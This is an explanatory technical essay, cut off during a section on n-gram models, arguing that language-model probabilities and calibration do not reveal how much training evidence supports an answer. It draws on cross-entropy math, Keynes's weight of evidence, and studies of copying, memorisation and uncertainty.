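# Why language models lack calibrated signals of how much training data supports an output

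## Next-word prediction, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A model's probability for an answer does not measure how well its training text supports that answer, as an example with two coins shows.

Suppose one coin has landed heads once in 2 throws and another has landed heads 500 times in 1,000. Both records give a probability of heads of 0.5, but the second contains far more evidence. If each coin lands heads once more, the share of heads rises to 0.67 for the first coin (2 of 3) and only to 0.5005 for the second (501 of 1,001). Someone who hears only "0.5" cannot tell which coin it describes. The user of a language model is in much the same position, because the output, like the 0.5, does not show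 how much training text supports it.

### From text to probabilities

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the network computes a raw score called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

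The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 10 to all four changes nothing. Engineers can widen the gaps by dividing every logit by a number below one, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Lowering the temperature adds no training text, so a high probability is not in itself a sign of much evidence.

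The network learns to produce useful logits by predicting the training text. At every position, the software looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. In the example, the loss is 0.82 if "all" comes next and 2.53 if "that" does (with natural logarithms). The software then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. The penalty does not depend on how many earlier documents led to a probability, and the prediction that minimises it provably does not depend on those counts either.

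A network with only this training is a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a fully open model family. The team trained its base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to prepare them for long documents. Post-training then turned the base models into assistants, using examples of good responses, pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Training on example responses still uses cross-entropy, but training on preferences and rewards uses other objectives, which don't require the model's probabilities to work as forecasts of text.

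### The probability of a whole answer

Most answers run to more than one token. The probability of the whole is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the question and on the tokens already in place:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token n | all earlier tokens)

If a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* and gives 0.9 to "Charles" and then 0.95 to "Darwin", the full name has probability 0.855. Each token's probability is multiplied in and none can exceed one, so the product shrinks as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.35, and fifty have about 0.005. A correct paragraph will therefore have a tiny probability even if thousands of books cover its subject.

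Phrasing has a similar effect. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the model has to divide its probability among them. If the three strings get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the model has put 0.95 on Paris, although no single string gets more than 0.5. Small changes of wording can also reverse a model's choice. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question whose correct option was "They slow down" and whose wrong option was "They speed up". When these were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", they got log-probabilities of −8.2 and −8.1, so the wrong option scored slightly higher. Length explains only part of such reversals. In about a quarter of the English cases where rewording turned a right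 choice into a wrong one, the chosen option was no shorter than the correct one. Lin and colleagues note that dividing the score by length reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

Counting meanings works better. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, used software to group them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 45 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.9. This is close to what people usually want from a first-order probability, the single number a model gives to an outcome. But it is still the same kind of number as the coin's 0.5. Drawing 5,000 answers would make the estimate more precise but add no information about the documents behind it.

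### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives 70% probability are correct. Training on cross-entropy tends to produce calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting a little probability away from its top answers to those questions would lower the loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type remains. They assume that training finds the easy ones, and their experiments are consistent with this. In more than 650 evaluations of models from four families, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Calibration often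 failed after post-training, and also when models reasoned step by step through mathematics.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The choice of bins can change which of two methods scores better, so small differences between methods mean little.

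Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about common facts and 100 about rare facts, and gives every answer a probability of 0.7. It gets 90 of the common facts right and 50 of the rare ones. In total, 140 of its 200 answers are right, or 70%, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall and its expected calibration error is zero. Yet it is underconfident by 20 points on the common facts and overconfident by 20 points on the rare ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same score.

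If the model had given 0.9 to the common facts and 0.5 to the rare ones, its calibration error would still be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.74. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. The 0.04 difference is grouping loss, which arises when cases with different true chances get the same score. In *Beyond calibration* (2022), Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux developed a way to estimate this loss in neural networks and found it in modern image and language networks. Even without grouping loss, the score would only estimate how likely an answer is to be right, so a common fact scored at 0.9 might rest on ten documents or ten million.

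In a real case similar to the invented one, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked the model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored its confidence in each answer by how consistent it was with repeated answers. Confidence matched accuracy well overall, but the match was better for well-known people, measured by the number of Wikipedia links to their pages, than for obscure ones. The differences between nationalities were larger, with satisfactory calibration for Americans and French people and very poor calibration for Indians and Chinese people. Across the study's wider set of questions, the model was more overconfident about obscure subjects.

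More recent models have similar trouble with the confidence they state in words or numbers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), models recommended products from Amazon's catalogue. The share of recommendations that matched the catalogue fell from 52.1% for popular target items to 28.2% for obscure ones with a Mistral model, and from 50.0% to 40.0% with a Claude model, but average stated confidence hardly changed. *I-CALM* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini give more false answers and are worse calibrated on rare facts than on common ones.

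Rarity may not explain all of these calibration errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for badly calibrated regions without defining the groups in advance. They tested 12 base models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and in those cases the worst region held 41% of the test questions on average. They do not explain why these regions are badly calibrated. Popularity, measured by Wikipedia links, is also only a proxy for how many training documents cover a subject. So there is good evidence that decent overall calibration can hide large errors in opposite directions, and that models are often overconfident about obscure subjects, but none of these experiments measured how much training text supported each answer.

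### Two kinds of uncertainty

A language model may assign the same probabilities when several answers are good as when it lacks the information to pick the only correct one. If asked to name a point of the compass, it may give north, east, south and west a probability of 0.25 each, and all four are good answers. It may give the same probabilities when asked which way the door of a certain village chapel faces. That question has only one correct answer, which perhaps appeared on one page of the training text and left no usable trace in the network.

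Uncertainty over the compass points is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from real variety in the outcomes and more data would not remove it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) use the standard example of a fair coin in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. Variety of wording is also a source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) observes that a model can have the answer and still spread its probability over several ways of phrasing it.

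Uncertainty over the chapel door is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the model's lack of knowledge and that more data or better learning could reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to work in a language with little available text. Adding text in more languages would help. Both kinds of uncertainty can occur in very similar sentences. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) compare "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. They stress that the degree of uncertainty alone does not show its source.

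The difference matters in practice because it makes sense to ask the user what they meant when a request is ambiguous, but to look up a missing fact.

There is an exact version of the distinction. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: four equal chances have an entropy of 2 bits, and certainty has an entropy of 0. Imagine a large collection of models, each weighted by how plausible the training data makes it. Then

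entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement between the models

The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement (the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model) is the epistemic part. On the compass question, every model in the collection spreads its probability evenly, so the 2 bits are all aleatoric. On the chapel question, the models might split into four equal groups, each assigning probability 1 to a different direction. The average prediction is again 0.25 for each direction, but each model's own prediction has zero entropy, so the 2 bits are all epistemic.

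A deployed language model is usually a single set of weights. With only one model, there is no disagreement to measure, so the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty and counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from missing knowledge. Lin and colleagues add that the split also depends on the class of models being compared.

Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not measure the evidence for an answer. The probability of an answer, the model's ignorance and the evidential support for the answer are three different quantities. Ignorance is a condition of the model, while evidential support is the training data that bears on an output, considered by its amount, independence and reliability. With coins, support and ignorance move together, since more throws leave less doubt about the coin's bias. In language models, they can vary separately. "North" has a probability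 of only 0.25 on the compass question, although the model has almost no ignorance and a vast amount of relevant training text. If the model had learned the one page about the chapel, it might give 0.95 to "west", with little epistemic uncertainty by the formula above, even though its single source could be mistaken. A model may also put nearly all its probability on 7,723 as the sum of 4,817 and 2,906 when no training document contains that sum, because it has learned addition from other examples. And a model may remain ignorant of a fact that appears on thousands of pages if they are in a language it learned badly.

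## What it means for training data to support an answer

Counting throws measures how much evidence we have about a coin because each throw is a separate, equally informative observation. But some training documents are copies of others, some come from better sources, and some bear on an answer without containing it. The amount of data supporting an answer can therefore be defined in several ways, which can give very different numbers.

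### Probability and weight

The idea that a probability does not measure the amount of evidence behind it predates computers. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated it by comparing samples of 2 and 1,000 beans from a bag, as Peden (2018) recounts in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) called the missing quantity "weight", meaning the total amount of relevant evidence for or against a conclusion. The conclusion's probability depends instead on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. New relevant evidence can therefore raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but on Keynes's account it always adds weight. If a coin's estimated probability of heads is 0.5, a hundred more throws, half of them heads, leave the estimate unchanged but add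 weight. In an example of Peden's, a forecast of calm weather lowers the probability that tomorrow will be windy, although the listener now has more evidence about tomorrow's wind.

Keynes also held that an argument has the same weight for a conclusion as for its negation, because evidence that helps prove one equally helps disprove the other. Weight therefore belongs to the question rather than to any one answer. A page about the village chapel bears equally on "the door faces west" and "the door does not face west".

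The weight of evidence can increase without making an estimate more precise. Suppose a quantity could be anything from 5 to 9, with 5 the most likely value, and new evidence then shows that it must be 5, 8 or 9. There is now more evidence, but the estimate of 5 may have a larger likely error. This matters for methods that use a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible values of the first-order probability. Such a distribution usually narrows as evidence comes in, but not always.

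Keynes was unsure that weight had much practical importance. He also thought that many pairs of arguments cannot be compared by weight. The comparison is clear when two arguments are for the same conclusion and one includes all the evidence of the other and more. Keynes later returned to the idea, as Runde (1990) notes in *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments*. In a footnote in the *General Theory*, he explains that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable" and refers readers to his earlier chapter on weight.

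Some later philosophers, including Runde and Brian Weatherson, have denied that new evidence always adds weight, and Peden agrees with them. In one of his examples, an urn holds 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones, so the chance of drawing blue is 0.1. We then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is between 0.2 and 1. This evidence is relevant, but it replaces an exact probability with a wide range. Peden defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's measure of weight, which is one minus the width of the range of probabilities that the evidence allows. In the example, the new evidence lowers this measure from 1 to 0.2.

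This dispute is partly about what "weight" means. Keynes's weight is the amount of relevant evidence, while Kyburg's measure shows how tightly the evidence constrains the probability, so a single precise record can receive the maximum score. Both are useful to know about a language model's answer, but only Keynes's weight reflects how much data there is.

### Five measures and five hard cases

At least five measures could turn "how much data" into something countable:

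- exact repetitions, the number of times a sentence occurs in the training text
- co-occurrences, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, such as "Darwin" and "*The Origin of Species*"
- independent sources, the number of separate origins behind those passages
- reliable sources, the number of those origins that are usually right about such matters
- counterfactual effect, the change in the model's output if the data had been missing from training.

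Five invented cases show where definitions of support can fail. A company claims in a press release that its battery lasts ten years, and 1,000 news sites reprint it. Thousands of pages repeat the falsehood that people use only 10% of their brains. A land register holds the only record of who owned a certain farm in 1870. No document contains the sum of 4,817 and 2,906, but a language model has learned to add. 500 documents give a painter's birth year as 1850, while 500 others, equally good and equally independent, give 1851.

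A sensible measure would count the press release as one interested source and rate support for the claim about brains as weak. It would rate support for the register entry and the sum as strong. For the painter, it would show plenty of evidence but no settled answer.

| Case | Exact repetitions | Co-occurrences | Independent sources | Reliable sources | Effect of removing one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
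| Press release | 1,000 (too high) | 1,000 or more (too high) | 1 (right) | 0 or 1 (right) | Almost none (misses the common source) |
| Popular falsehood | Thousands (too high) | Thousands, including corrections (too high) | Often many (too high) | Few (right) | Almost none (thousands of pages remain) |
| Register entry | 1 (too low) | 1 (too low) | 1 (too low) | 1 (too low unless quality counts) | Large if the model learned it, otherwise none |
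| Unseen sum | 0 (too low) | 0 (too low) | 0 (too low) | 0 (too low) | Almost none (too low) |
| Painter, "1850" | 500 (hides the conflict) | 500 or more (hides the conflict) | 500 (hides the conflict) | 500 (hides the conflict) | Almost none (hides the conflict) |

Co-occurrence counts include paraphrases, which counts of exact repetition miss, but they also include pages that mention both terms without making the claim. For example, an article that debunks the claim about brains adds to the count meant to measure support for it.

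### Copies and sources

Copying is common enough to distort any count of documents. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies at other outlets and found one for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection and therefore most of the possible matches. In a check of 150 matched pairs, 123 were dependent. Most of these were stories from a news agency (52), articles shared between papers with the same owner (40) or other syndicated material (22).

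Counting independent sources is the right response in principle, but software has trouble doing it. The detector in this study matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that three language models had reworded. Even at a detection rate of 92%, the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and each missed copy is counted as a new source. A second method, which compared the names and figures in two articles, caught most of the machine rewrites, but it recognised only 17% of 63 real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists usually add details.

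Language models can also be poor at discounting copies. Metales and colleagues showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims in them were true. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the false claims when it saw a single report, and 90% when it saw three identical reprints from different outlets instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose only from 64% to 76%, not a significant change. With a note saying that the reports had one source, Gemini accepted none of the false claims, but it rejected the true ones as well, so it seems to have taken the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count the reports as one source.

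These reports were in the prompt, but the team also trained a small model on a stream of similar reports. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it learned from every copy and 83% when it learned each claim once. Training also replayed earlier claims, so "once" did not mean a single exposure. Still, a press release copied 1,000 times may lead to much the same answer as one that appears once.

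A rule that demands two independent sources would reject the farm's entry in the land register, even though one very reliable source can support an answer better than several ordinary ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and an ordinary source gives the right one 80% of the time. One report makes its answer 80% probable. A second independent report of the same answer raises this to 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%, and a third raises it to 98.5%. If the later reports are only reprints of the first, the probability stays at 80%, however many there are. A single entry in a register that is right 99% of the time makes its answer 99% probable.

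It is hard to judge a text's reliability from the text itself, although models do respond to labels naming its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people and things. The models generally preferred a government body's table to a newspaper's, and a newspaper's to one from a private person or a social media user. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models switched to it from the government's, although no new source had been added. When a single table was attributed to two social media users, the models still preferred the government's. So they responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of sources.

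### Removing the data

The counterfactual measure has an exact definition, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted from work on image classifiers. One trains many models on random subsets of the data and sorts them by whether their subset included a document x. Then

memorisation of x = average accuracy on x of the models trained with x − average accuracy on x of the models trained without it

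Accuracy here is the share of x's tokens that a model predicts correctly. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on another text measures x's influence on that text.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about 2 million documents, and scored each document by how much better models predicted it when it was in their training data. Pages with many near-copies scored low, because a model that misses one copy can learn the same text from another. Among some 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the score and the number of duplicates was −0.39. The score is useful for finding rare memorised text, which was their aim, but as a measure of support it makes the best-known facts look unsupported.

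One could instead delete all the documents with the same origin, which would remove the battery claim along with its press release. But this again requires detecting which documents are copies, which is difficult. Deletion also measures how much the model depends on the data, regardless of its quality. Deleting every page with the false claim about brains might change the model's answer a great deal.

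Support for the unseen sum is spread over many examples of addition. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. It used influence functions, which approximate the effect of deleting a document without retraining the model. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence answers to others that needed the same procedure, such as finding the slope of a line.

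How much a learned rule supports an answer depends on how far the model can generalize the rule. The small network in *Too Big to Think* (2025) correctly answered sums of single-digit numbers that it had never seen, such as 5 + 7, but got none right when the numbers ranged up to 19. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic failed in the same way when the numbers had more digits than those in training. Larger models generalize much further, but their support is still hard to measure because one unseen sum can have strong indirect support and another hardly any, while a search of the training data for the sums themselves finds no matches for either.

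### Evidence on both sides

Suppose 500 documents say a painter was born in 1850 and another 500 say 1851. Any measure that counts only the documents supporting one answer will miss this conflict. Keynes's distinction between probability and weight of evidence captures it, because the probability of 1850 is 0.5 and the weight is that of all 1,000 documents. A model with no information about the painter except that he was born in one of those two years would also give 0.5, but with far less evidence.

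Equal numbers of documents do not always produce equal probabilities. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give each solution half the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability when the errors were random, but about 49% when the errors followed one consistent false rule. The three smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions in either condition.

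A false rule can therefore compete with the truth if it is consistent, which may also apply to popular myths, although one false rule of a different design lost to the truth by 44% to 56%. The reason for the 59% result is still unknown. Krestnikov suspected that correct solutions win because they are easier to compress, but two experiments failed to show this.

A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect conflicting evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo science questions with a helpful passage, and its stated confidence averaged 0.943. When they added sentences that contradicted half of the passage, the average was 0.945. Accuracy hardly changed either, so ignoring the contradictions did no harm in this case, but a user who saw only the confidence would not have known about them.

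No single count gets all five cases right, so a description of evidential support should include the amount of relevant data for and against an answer, the number of independent sources, their reliability, and whether the data contains the answer or bears on it through a rule.

### Ignorance without lack of data, and the reverse

Even a complete description of the training data would not show what the model had learned from it, as the chapel page and the unseen sum illustrate. The model's ignorance is low in three of the four cases below, although the number of documents ranges from none to many.

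| Case | Documents that contain the answer | Model's ignorance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen often and learned | Many | Low | The capital of France |
| Seen often but not learned | Many | High | A fact on thousands of pages in a language the model learned badly |
| Seen once and memorised | One | Low | An unusual notice that the model can recite |
| Never seen but correctly inferred | None | Low | The sum of 4,817 and 2,906 |

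Some experimental evidence supports each of the less obvious rows. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports on training Qwen3-8B with documents about 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief in them was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Because the facts were false, the model's earlier training may have worked against them, so this is not purely a case of failing to learn. But it shows that five times as many documents can make little difference.

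The most strongly memorised text that Zhang and colleagues list is a news item in capital letters. Models trained on it predicted its tokens with an accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models trained without it. But each model went through its training data 60 times, so it trained 60 times on a document that occurred only once in the data.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes puzzles in invented languages, whose answers never occurred in the training data. A search of eight popular training corpora showed that, for at least two of the puzzles, word sequences in the corpora did not predict the correct answers. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found few of his four-digit and six-digit test sums in the public post-training data of Olmo 3, but he could not rule out that they had appeared in the pretraining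 data.

### What a support signal would have to predict

Researchers can check confidence against accuracy, but a support signal needs a target of its own.

One possible measure of support is the effective count, the number of independent observations that would justify a prediction's resistance to new evidence. For the two coins, it is 2 and 1,000. A signal would be calibrated if, for example, answers rated about 10 had a true effective count that averaged about 10. Keynes's doubts about comparing weights apply here, since it is unclear how many observations a learned rule for addition is worth. It would be safer to start with facts that a model can only have learned from documents.

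For ordinary web text, nobody knows the true effective count, because some copies go undetected and the sources' error rates are unknown. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing the training data themselves. They would invent people and facts, decide how many independent sources report each fact and how often each source errs, and add a known number of copies. They could then calculate the correct probability for each fact, as in the calculation with the 80% sources, and how much one more report should change it. Metales and colleagues built a simulated stream like this, with one, two or three independent origins for each true fact, but used it to test rules for accepting claims.

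A second check, for models trained on real text, is to remove a source and retrain. If a signal indicates that an answer depends on a single source, retraining without that source should usually make the answer disappear. If it indicates fifty sources, removing one should change little. This check takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues found that their memorisation rankings became stable only with about 100 models or more, and those models were small, with 112 million parameters each. The check would also test only whether the model depends on its sources, not whether those sources are reliable.

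A signal that only copied the model's confidence could pass either test. Models tend to do better on well-documented facts, so their confidence will often rise with the number of sources. Each test therefore has to compare answers with the same first-order probability, such as two answers at 0.9, one supported by a single source and the other by fifty.

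## How likelihood training keeps proportions and loses counts

Two answers can have the same first-order probability but very different amounts of supporting data, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the training text, regardless of how many observations they are based on. Regrouping the terms of the loss is enough to prove that the minimum is there.

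### Where the count goes

The training loss is an average over all positions in the text, and many positions have the same context, meaning the tokens that come before. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups these positions together. One of his examples is the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which might come before "doctor" in some documents and "lawyer" or "mother" in others. Suppose a context c occurs n_c times among N positions, and token z comes next in a share p(z | c) of those cases. If the model gives that token a probability of q(z | c), then

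loss = sum over contexts of (n_c ÷ N) × [ − sum over tokens of p(z | c) × log q(z | c) ]

The expression in square brackets is the cross-entropy between the observed proportions and the model's prediction. The count n_c appears only in front of the brackets, where it sets how much the context contributes to the total.

The bracket splits into the entropy of the observed proportions, which the model cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between p and q. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. So if the model can set its prediction for each context separately, the loss is lowest when q equals p in every context. A larger n_c makes the loss rise more steeply away from that minimum but does not move it.

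Suppose one context occurs 3 times, twice before "doctor" and once before "lawyer", and another occurs 3,000 times, with "doctor" next in 2,000 cases and "lawyer" in 1,000. The best prediction after both is 2/3 for "doctor" and 1/3 for "lawyer". The best gap between the two logits is also the same, because it is the logarithm of the ratio between the proportions, and 2 ÷ 1 equals 2,000 ÷ 1,000. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) has a similar example, in which a model encounters a question either 3 or 3,000 times with the same three answers and ends up with the same probabilities. (Whether the overall scale of the logits retains the count is a separate question.)

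The ideal probability is 1 both for a fact that occurs once, where the observed proportion is 1 out of 1, and for a fact that occurs 1,000 times without contradiction, where it is 1,000 out of 1,000. Softmax never gives exactly 1, because it gives every token some probability, but a network's output can get arbitrarily close to 1 as its weights grow. Thrampoulidis gives the exact conditions under which a linear model can approach the ideal in all contexts at once.

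The count does affect the path to the minimum. Training changes the network in proportion to the slope of the loss, which for the logit of token z after context c is

(n_c ÷ N) × (q(z | c) − p(z | c))

If the model's predictions for two contexts are equally wrong, the context that occurs 1,000 times as often gets a correction 1,000 times as large. Both corrections shrink to zero as the predicted probabilities q approach the training-data proportions p. Training never compares the network's outputs with n_c, the number of times context c occurs, so the network is never penalised for failing to represent that count.

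Making 1,000 copies of the entire corpus leaves the loss unchanged because n_c and N grow by the same factor. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, saw this cancellation in bigram models, which predict each word from the one before. Duplicating some of the training examples distorted the models' probabilities, but the distortion disappeared when they duplicated all of them.

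A language model also predicts the words of the question, but their probability again reflects a share of the training data rather than a count. An ideal model would give any opening sentence a probability equal to the share of training documents that begin with it. This probability is a clue to how much people write about a subject, but it applies to only one exact wording in one position. The support for a fact may be scattered over many wordings, and over data that bears on the fact only through a rule.

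### The shrinkage objection

Someone who has seen a coin land heads in its only throw would be unwise to give heads a probability of 1. After k successes in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next success a probability of (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), as if the record had one more success and one more failure. This is the correct prediction if every possible bias of the coin was equally likely at first. One head in one throw gives 0.667, and 1,000 heads in 1,000 throws give 0.999. Such estimates are called shrinkage because they pull proportions towards the middle, more strongly when there is less data, so a model that made them might seem to preserve the count.

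It would not, because many different records lead to the same estimate:

| Record | Observed share | Estimate, (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) | Estimate after one more success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 1.000 | 0.6667 | 0.7500 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.750 | 0.6667 | 0.7143 |
| 5 in 7 | 0.714 | 0.6667 | 0.7000 |
| 667 in 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.6667 | 0.6670 |

All four estimates are exactly 2/3. A record has two quantities, k heads and n throws, and one estimate cannot determine both. The rule does not change the estimate for 1 head in 2 throws or for 500 in 1,000, which is 0.5 in both cases.

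Shrinkage does reveal the count in the special case where a user already knows that all the observations agree. An estimate of 0.9 can then come only from 8 successes in 8 trials. But 899 successes in 998 trials also give 0.9, so the user would first have to know that no document disagrees, which is part of what a support signal is meant to show.

The user would also have to know how strongly the model shrinks its estimates. If the rule added 0.01 to each side instead of 1, a single success would give 0.99. Weak shrinkage makes sense for many facts. A model can learn from other people's birthdays that each person has only one and that documents rarely disagree about it, so one clear statement justifies a high probability. A good forecaster would be almost as confident about a birthday it had read once as about one it had read 1,000 times.

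### Why real networks leave some traces

The derivation assumed that the model can set its prediction for each context separately, but no real network can do this for all its training text. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model can match arbitrary predictions exactly in at most P ÷ (V − 1) contexts, where P is the number of parameters and V is the vocabulary size. With 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 70,000 contexts, whereas the Olmo 3 base models trained on trillions of tokens. Real text is far from arbitrary, so networks can approximate the right prediction in vastly more contexts, but they still can't fit everything. The loss weights each context by n_c ÷ N, so a given error adds 1,000 times as much to the loss in a context that occurs 1,000 times as often. Training therefore tends to fit common contexts better.

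Networks also share their weights between contexts, because almost every long context occurs only once and a model that treated each one separately could predict nothing new. But sharing mixes the records of different contexts. The extreme case is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". After "out of", a trigram model must make the same prediction in both sentences. Suppose the first sentence occurs 900 times and the second 100 times. The loss is then lowest if the model gives "her" 0.9 and "his" 0.1. The word "his" gets only 0.1 in the second sentence, although it was correct there all 100 times. This low probability reflects the sentence's rarity, but it depends just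 as much on how common the other sentence is.

A third departure comes from stopping before the loss reaches its minimum. If each context has its own logits, training changes them in very small steps, and two answers start at a probability of 0.5 each, then a fact that occurs once follows the same path towards 1 as a fact that occurs 1,000 times, but 1,000 times more slowly. When the common fact reaches 0.999, the rare one is at 0.61. If training stops there, the rare fact is easy to spot, provided that the data gives only one answer for each fact and that all the facts were learned in this way. But a fully learned answer that 610 of 1,000 sources support would also have a probability of 0.61, and the answer to a sum that never appeared in training may have a probability near 1.

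Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, tested whether a small transformer's predictions carry a usable signal of how much training data supports them. The model learned to predict the text of *Moby-Dick* one character at a time, and Wang counted how often each eight-character string occurred in the million characters of training text. If uncertainty were a sign of missing data, the predictions should have higher entropy after strings that never occurred in training. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the next character was about as predictable after unseen strings as after seen ones, and entropy picked out the unseen strings with an AUROC of 0.490, which is no better than chance.

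Wang then gave the model a second output and trained it to match the counts, while withholding the counts of 20% of the strings. This raised the AUROC for unseen strings to 0.772. Wang also tested pairs of strings from the withheld group. In each pair, one string had occurred at most twice and the other at least 20 times, but an ordinary model predicted the same character for both with nearly the same confidence. The new output ranked the more frequent string higher in 82% of the pairs, compared with 52% when the model had the second output but no counts to match. So the network could learn something about counts when it was trained to match them, but not merely from having a second output.

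This was a tiny two-layer model trained on little more than one pass through a single novel, and larger models may behave differently. The experiment also shows that the amount of training data behind a prediction is a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct. In the model trained on counts, 56% of errors came after strings that had occurred in training, and sorting predictions by estimated support was much worse at finding errors than sorting them by entropy.

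### Models that stored their counts

Before neural networks replaced them, the standard language models kept the counts. An n-gram model is a table of how often each sequence of n words occurs in the training text. It estimates the probability of the next word by dividing the count of the whole sequence by the count of its first n−1 words. Both counts stay in the table, and engineers used them to decide how much weight to give each proportion.

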